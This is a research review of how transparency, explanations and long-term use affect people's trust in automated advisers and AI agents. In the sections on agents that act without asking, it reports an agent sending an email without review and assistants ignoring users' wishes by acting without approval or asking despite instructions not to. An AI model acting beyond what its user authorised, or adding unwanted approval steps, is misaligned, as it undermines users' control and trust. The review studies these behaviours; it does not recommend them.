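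A detector can catch most threats even though many of its alarms are false. Suppose 10 out of 100 images contain a threat, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the images with threats and 90% of those without. It will raise nine correct alarms and nine false ones, so an alarm is right only half the time. A user deciding whether to trust an alarm needs to know this probability. If she reads "detects 90% of threats" instead, she may well trust alarms far too much.

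Other studies that Luo and colleagues review also gave mixed results. Pilots who saw up-to-date information about an icing-assistance system's confidence had fewer icing-related stalls. In another experiment, telling people whether an aid would catch "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of events did not clearly improve trust or performance.

### Explaining the strategy in advance

Pharmer and colleagues also report a more encouraging result for instructions before use. A ship that has to give way to another should generally turn right and pass behind it. In an earlier study, people followed the aid's correct advice to turn left only 48% of the time. In the new experiment, 72 students learned that the aid took the right-turn rule into account along with safety and efficiency, and they followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time.

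This makes sense if people had assumed that the aid did not know the rule. Once they knew that it had weighed the rule against other goals, a left turn looked like a deliberate exception. The students were also less likely than people in the earlier study to follow wrong advice (68% compared with 85%).

But the researchers had changed the aid as well as the instructions. The earlier version ignored the right-turn rule, while the new one included it in its calculations. The students may have followed the better advice because it made more sense to them. The comparison was also between separate studies, so students were not randomly assigned to one version or the other. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to give two groups the same aid and explain its strategy to only one.

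This experiment measured trust once, at the end, so it does not show whether explaining the strategy helps trust grow. The treasure hunt comes closest to testing whether it does over repeated use. Its display gave reasons for individual moves, but every move followed the same rule of choosing the square with the highest expected score, so players could learn the general strategy from the display. The interview-labelling study also tracked trust repeatedly, but its explanations listed the words behind each label without describing how the program learned. Neither experiment compared a general description of the strategy with reasons for individual actions.

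Such a comparison would help designers choose what to show users. One good description may be enough for a simple rule, but if the strategy changes with the situation, users may need an explanation when the agent surprises them.

### Letting users ask for more

Letting people decide when they want an explanation is one way to avoid overwhelming them. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, who used an adviser that was right 80% of the time. On each mission, participants could choose to see the adviser's detailed calculations, and they did so on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second.

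People were no more accurate when they could choose between the basic and detailed versions than when they always received either one. In the first experiment, having the choice also raised their workload. In the second, people trusted the adviser more when they could choose than when they always received the basic version, but they did not use its advice significantly better.

In the first experiment, people tended to ask for details on missions they had rated as harder. Their average difficulty rating was 5.5 out of 10 for these missions and 3.9 for the others. They did not ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Someone who wrongly thinks a case is easy is therefore less likely to request the explanation that might correct her.

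The second experiment also suggests that people need practice to benefit from details. In the first 50 missions, people who saw the detailed version were no better at telling good advice from bad than those who saw the basic version. In the last 50 missions, people who saw the detailed version were better at this than those who saw the basic one. A short test of an unfamiliar display may therefore miss benefits that appear later.

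Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tried a similar approach with 30 drivers in a simulator. The simulated car drove itself but asked the driver to take over in situations such as roadworks or fog. On the first drive, a small robot in the car gave each instruction with the reasons for it. On the second, it gave a short message, and drivers could ask for more. The information was always accurate for half the drivers and 67% accurate for the others.

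Rated trust did not differ significantly between conditions. Drivers complied less often with the inaccurate robot than with the accurate one when messages were short, but about equally often with both when messages were full. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations can prevent people from adjusting their trust to an unreliable agent.

That conclusion rests on very few decisions, since drivers refused only nine of 240 requests in the whole experiment. All drivers also received full messages first, so they may have become more sceptical simply because they had spent longer with the inaccurate robot. It is also unclear whether refusing was the right response, because the robot could be wrong about a detail even when the driver had good reason to take control.

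### Why explanations may fail

People may not read explanations, or may stop after the first few. Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for more information, and 33 of the 161 students in the two vehicle experiments never chose the detailed calculations. But not every disappointing result is due to people ignoring the explanation. In the hostile-ship task, people took 2.3 seconds over their move when the explanation first appeared, compared with 1.7 on the move before. Patton and colleagues conclude that participants had at least noticed the information. The participants may not have had enough working memory left to use it while following six ships.

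The explanation may also have told participants little they did not already know. Among those who identified the right ship, 93% also identified its behaviour correctly, with or without the explanation. Once the aid had highlighted a ship, participants could see for themselves whether that ship was hunting or shadowing. They needed help instead with judging whether the aid had highlighted the right ship.

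Explaining one action may not reveal the agent's strategy. The aid in this task counted how often each ship moved as a hostile ship would have. An innocent ship on patrol could therefore look hostile if the participant was travelling in the same direction. The message that a ship had shadowed the participant for 13 of 15 moves would then be true but misleading. A general description of the strategy could have included a warning about this weakness and advice to change course often, so that innocent and hostile ships would behave differently.

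Explanations can also lead people to accept wrong advice. An orderly graph may make a bad recommendation look as if someone has checked it. In Tatasciore and colleagues' pooled result, people became more inclined to agree but no better at rejecting errors, which fits this concern. Their detailed graphs could reveal mistakes, because a storm the adviser had overlooked would have no symbol. But users had to compare the graph with the map to notice, and people who trust an adviser may not do that.

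An explanation can also protect trust after a failure. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people looked for camouflaged soldiers with an imperfect detector. Trust fell after the detector made a mistake unless people knew why it might err, for instance because a tree's shadow can resemble a person. Wang and colleagues point out that such an explanation works more or less as an excuse. It makes an error less surprising, but helps only if users can recognise the next misleading shadow.

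People can feel that they understand an agent when they don't. In the building-search experiment, participants who saw the faulty robot's confidence rated their understanding of its decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those who saw only its decisions. But the confidence figure did not show how the robot made decisions or that its camera was broken. It helped participants use the robot more safely, but they would not have known what to repair.

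### When lower trust is a success

Many of these results are disappointing only if transparency is meant to raise trust. An accurate account of a poor agent should often lower it. Julie Shah, who co-wrote the 2017 threat-detection study, says in Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* that increasing trust "is not the right goal". She argues that designers should help people calibrate it instead.

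This is a good defence of transparency, and it means that average trust can hide an explanation's effect. Suppose people rate their trust at 74 for both an agent that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. An explanation then raises trust in the better agent to 88 and lowers trust in the worse one to 60. The average is still 74, so a study that combined the two agents would find no effect on trust, although the explanation had made trust far more accurate.

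Gegoff and colleagues varied both transparency and reliability but did not find this pattern. People trusted the more reliable adviser more (3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one), but seeing the calculations did not significantly change that difference.

In the building-search experiment, explanations reduced the difference in trust between the perfect robot and the faulty one. Trust in the perfect robot was 2.08 points higher without explanations, but the difference was 0.03 when the robots gave confidence figures. Based on the ratings alone, explanations seem to have made people worse at judging the robots.

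When shown confidence figures, people using the faulty robot made the correct choice 92% of the time, nearly as often as people using the perfect robot without explanations. The faulty robot had become almost as useful because its users could better judge when to ignore it. If trust means expecting an agent to help one reach a goal, it was reasonable to rate the two robots similarly.

A single overall trust rating cannot distinguish this kind of well-founded trust from uncritical acceptance. Researchers could ask users how much they trust each recommendation before revealing whether it is correct. Good explanations should raise trust in correct recommendations and lower it in wrong ones, even if average trust stays the same.

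## Does trust stall when people use AI agents for weeks or months?

Most experiments on trust in automation last no more than an hour or two. Longer studies suggest that trust can keep growing over weeks or even years, including when people know the system makes mistakes. But none of the studies below compares an opaque agent with an equally capable one whose strategy users understand, so they can't show whether that understanding would have made trust grow faster. Many newer agents run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These agents explain themselves fluently, and their behaviour can change with each update.

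### Years with a planning system

For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology interviewed logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts' trust in the system had grown, even though they could point to its imperfections.

Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system had disrupted this growth and made it harder to understand and control the system. This fits the idea that trust grows less easily when people lose track of how an agent works. But the changes may also have made some plans worse, and interviews cannot separate the two effects.

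The experts sometimes overrode the system's correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being, which would look like distrust if trust were measured by how many plans they accepted. The interviews also relied on people's memories of how their trust had changed, and may have missed people who had given up on the system and left.

In an earlier study by Kahr and colleagues, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. Reported trust rose significantly over the 20 cases when the model was accurate, and reliance did not decline. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they raised it when the model was accurate. The study compared two kinds of explanation, so it does not show what happens when a model gives none.

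Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, adds an experiment in which people planned deliveries with an AI system in four sessions over two weeks. Across her studies, she found that early experiences could anchor people's behaviour, so they relied on a system too much or too little for a while after its performance changed. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, though not always appropriately.

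*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer et al., 2021) followed 201 people through three online sessions within a week. In each session, participants searched for two houses that met a list of requirements and could ask an automated adviser for help. Within each session, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. Participants rated their trust on a 12-item scale after each session.

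First impressions mattered, as average trust over the week was higher when the adviser's only good session came first than when it came last. But trust could recover. When the adviser was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust rose after each good session.

Reliance also grew in the group whose adviser was always right. Among people who looked at its suggestion, 35% submitted it on the first search and 89% on the last. The adviser only claimed that the house it presented met the requirements, but users could check this themselves. So people may come to rely on an agent without seeing how it works, at least when they can easily verify its answers.

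Twenty-six participants never used the adviser, and the researchers excluded them from the trust analysis. These people learned nothing about how well it worked, as in the feedback trap described earlier. Six searches are too few to show whether trust would level off over a longer period, and Tolmeijer and colleagues leave that question open.

### More predictable, but little more trusted

If opacity limits trust, trust should rise as people learn how an agent behaves. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on this in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, a study of 71 students who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on language models.

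The students first attended an 80-minute class in which the instructor explained how such models produce text and showed Copilot giving both right and wrong answers. They then spent ten days using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. They rated the same six statements before the class, after it and after the project. Four of these were:

| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Before class | After class | After project |
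| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I understand how Copilot behaves and know what it will do next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |

Students felt that Copilot had become much more predictable, but their overall trust rose by only 0.19 points, and neither step of that rise was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that opacity was the main limit on their trust. However, the researchers did not test whether students could actually predict Copilot's behaviour, and no group went without the explanation of how it worked.

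Average trust stayed nearly flat, but students differed widely. After the project, 39% said their trust had risen during it and 37% said it had fallen. Students whose trust rose most often mentioned correct code, while those whose trust fell most often mentioned incorrect code and the need for a competent programmer to step in. Some students whose trust stayed the same said Copilot had performed as they expected, so their plateau may have been justified. Shah and colleagues did not compare each student's trust with how well Copilot had worked for them, so it is unclear whose trust was accurate.

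Over shorter periods, trust in language models can rise steadily. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people writing with a language model reported 0.111 points more trust with each turn, on a seven-point scale. At that pace, someone who started at 4 would reach the top of the scale after about 27 turns, so the rise could not continue for weeks. The writers' belief in their own ability fell by 0.115 points per turn, which could lead them to rely on the model more even if their trust stopped growing.

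*Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people in every experimental group found a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it. Feeling closer to the chatbot might raise users' trust even if they learn nothing new about how it works.

Ten days may still be too short to see trust level off. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) studied a chatbot for four weeks because earlier work suggested that non-linear patterns take at least that long to emerge.

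### Plausible plans can win trust when they are wrong

An agent that runs on a language model can write out its plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested such an agent with 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage.

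Taking part helped people fix weak plans and correct errors during execution, but it did not help them judge when to trust the outcome. He and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans seemed plausible. Taking part also required considerable mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse.

A plan can make an agent's next steps clear without showing whether they will work. For example, "find a flight, check the price, pay" looks sensible even if the agent has the wrong date. A user who reads such a plan may feel she understands the agent and stop looking for errors.

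Fluent explanations carry a similar risk. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) points to evidence that fluency can make wrong answers seem credible. An explanation may also fail to describe how the agent reached its answer, so the user could believe she understood the agent's strategy when she did not.

The effect of plans and explanations may change with repeated use. De Jong warns that people may learn to respond automatically to prompts that ask them to reflect on an AI's answer. They might also start to skim an agent's plans after seeing hundreds. But people in the vehicle-choice experiments benefited from detailed information only after practice. A single session cannot show which effect would prevail over several months.

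### Agents that act without asking

Chatbot users can read an answer before acting on it, but an agent may act before its user has reviewed anything. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to delegate to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages and change files on a user's computer. The students rated each task from 1 to 5 during a session of about 45 minutes.

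| Task, in the order students did them | Success | Trust | Knew beforehand what it would do | Wanted it to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 2.40 |

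Students trusted the agent least when it sent the email. All 20 objected that it had not shown them the message or asked for confirmation first. One student had told it to send the email once it was written but still expected a chance to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, which is a user's unhappiness that the agent did something she would not have authorised, even if it did it well.

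Students could see some of what the agent was doing. Its chat window showed its actions and reasoning, and another window showed its work with files. But students could not see the email before it went out, and eight were surprised to find that the agent had also saved a schedule as a file. Fifteen of the 20 asked for better previews.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, so poorer work may explain part of the drop in trust. Across the five ratings, trust fell suddenly, recovered quickly and then stopped growing. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, and these changes probably had more to do with the tasks than with how much experience students had.

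*Foundations of Proactive Agents* covers a longer period, but only through the logs of a simulated week described earlier. The assistant always respected the user's wishes about when to act and when to ask in some logs, never did in others, and did so inconsistently in the rest. Average trust rose by 0.17 points on a five-point scale when the assistant respected those wishes twice in a row, and fell by 0.44 points when it ignored them twice in a row. The small rise is not evidence of a stall, because trust in the assistant that respected the user's wishes was already high.

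Trust also fell when the assistant asked for approval too often. One participant stopped trusting it after it asked twice despite instructions not to. But people were more forgiving of caution than of overstepping. Participants compared an assistant that handled approval as the user wanted but left out some details with one that did complete work but handled approval the wrong way. They preferred the first in 68% of comparisons when the user wanted to approve each action, but in only 15% when the user had given the assistant full authority to act without asking.

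These participants judged logs rather than using the agent themselves, so its work saved them no time and its mistakes caused them no inconvenience. Each log focused on three occasions, so a single unwelcome action made up a third of the record. In real use, dozens of uneventful tasks might weaken the effect of such an action, or an interruption at a bad moment might make it worse. The survey also reminded participants of their previous rating before asking for a new one, which may have encouraged them to report a change.

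Simulated users are not yet a good substitute for people in longer studies. In the same paper, language models rated trust in agents over scenarios of seven to ten simulated days. Their ratings mostly followed how well an agent did its work and changed fairly little when it overstepped the user's wishes.

### Why rising use does not show rising trust

According to *Tailored to you*, around a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults in recent surveys reported using AI every day. People may use AI because it saves time or their employer expects it, while still checking everything it produces.

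Lower costs can also increase use without any change in trust. In the earlier example based on Arghal and colleagues' model, delegating was the user's best choice only if the agent had more than a 70% chance of success. If the agent's fee fell to zero, that threshold would drop to 60%. A user who thinks the agent has a 65% chance of success would then start delegating without trusting it any more.

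*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 people, most of them young adults, and found that more frequent users tended to report more trust. But it surveyed them only once, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT increased their trust or whether people who already trusted ChatGPT used it more.

Repeated surveys can mislead too if the users change. Suppose 20 people use an agent and their average trust is 70 out of 100. A year later their average has risen to 75, but 30 new users have joined with an average of 50. The overall average has fallen to 60, although nobody has lost trust. If dissatisfied users leave, the average can rise although nobody has gained trust.

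Reports on the logistics industry suggest that AI use can grow alongside unease about it. BCG's *AI Is Already Moving the Logistics Industry Forward* reports that logistics firms were more convinced of AI's value than in 2025 and had begun to adopt it. Yet an executive quoted in Tech.co's *Is the Logistics Industry Turning Against AI in 2026?* says much of the negative sentiment about AI comes from firms adopting it too quickly, without enough oversight. Believing in AI's value or being uneasy about its adoption is not the same as trusting or distrusting a particular agent.

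People's accounts of their own caution can also be unreliable. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they checked everything a language model produced, but they accepted its summaries uncritically. A survey could therefore record low trust among people who rely heavily on a model.

### When the agent and the tasks keep changing

An update can make a user's trust out of date by changing how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent gets 35 of its first 50 tasks right, and an update then raises its success rate from 70% to 90%. A user who weights all past tasks equally would expect it to succeed 73% of the time after ten more tasks and 80% after fifty more. Her trust would still be 10 points too low, even if she understood the agent's strategy perfectly. If the update had made the agent worse, her trust would be too high.

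Users may also fail to notice when an agent improves. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) argue in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* that trust may recover slowly after errors if people cannot judge an AI's accuracy, even when the AI gets better. An update can also change an agent's strategy without changing its success rate, so a user who had learned to predict the agent would have to learn its new strategy.

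Even without an update, an agent may do the same task differently each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this as *trajectory consistency*. One version counts the steps that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one run into another, divides that count by the number of steps in the longer run, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, but reads, edits, saves and tests on the next. Turning the first run into the second takes two changes, removing the search and adding the save. Each run has four steps, so the consistency is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

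Both runs might succeed, but a user trying to learn the agent's strategy would find it harder to spot a pattern. Researchers could therefore use the measure to choose agents that are equally able but differ in how regularly they behave. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases.

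Long use can also hide errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields and found that even the most advanced models it tested damaged an average of 25% of a document's content. The errors were infrequent but severe, and they built up without warning. An average loss of 1.4% per step would reach about 25% after 20 steps. A user who checked only the latest edit might see little wrong and mistakenly trust the model more over time.

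People also change which tasks they delegate. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), some users of language models described losing trust and giving up on them, while others kept adjusting what they handed over. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. If a user starts with easy tasks and later gives it an equal mix, its success rate will fall from 95% to 82.5%. A trust rating that stayed at 85 out of 100 would look like a stall, even though it was too low at first and about right later.

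Results in everyday work can also vary by chance. *Missing Pieces* (2024), which tracked 51 gig drivers' trust in an AI scheduling tool, notes that following an AI's recommendation in such uncertain work can lead to a wide range of outcomes. After a bad week, a driver may blame the tool for a lack of customers.

Researchers would need to adapt the earlier comparison of readable and opaque agents to study whether opacity limits trust over months. They could keep some users on a fixed version of each agent and record every update the others receive. They could also give everyone the same few tasks each week, measure trust separately for each kind of task, and keep surveying people who stop using the agent.
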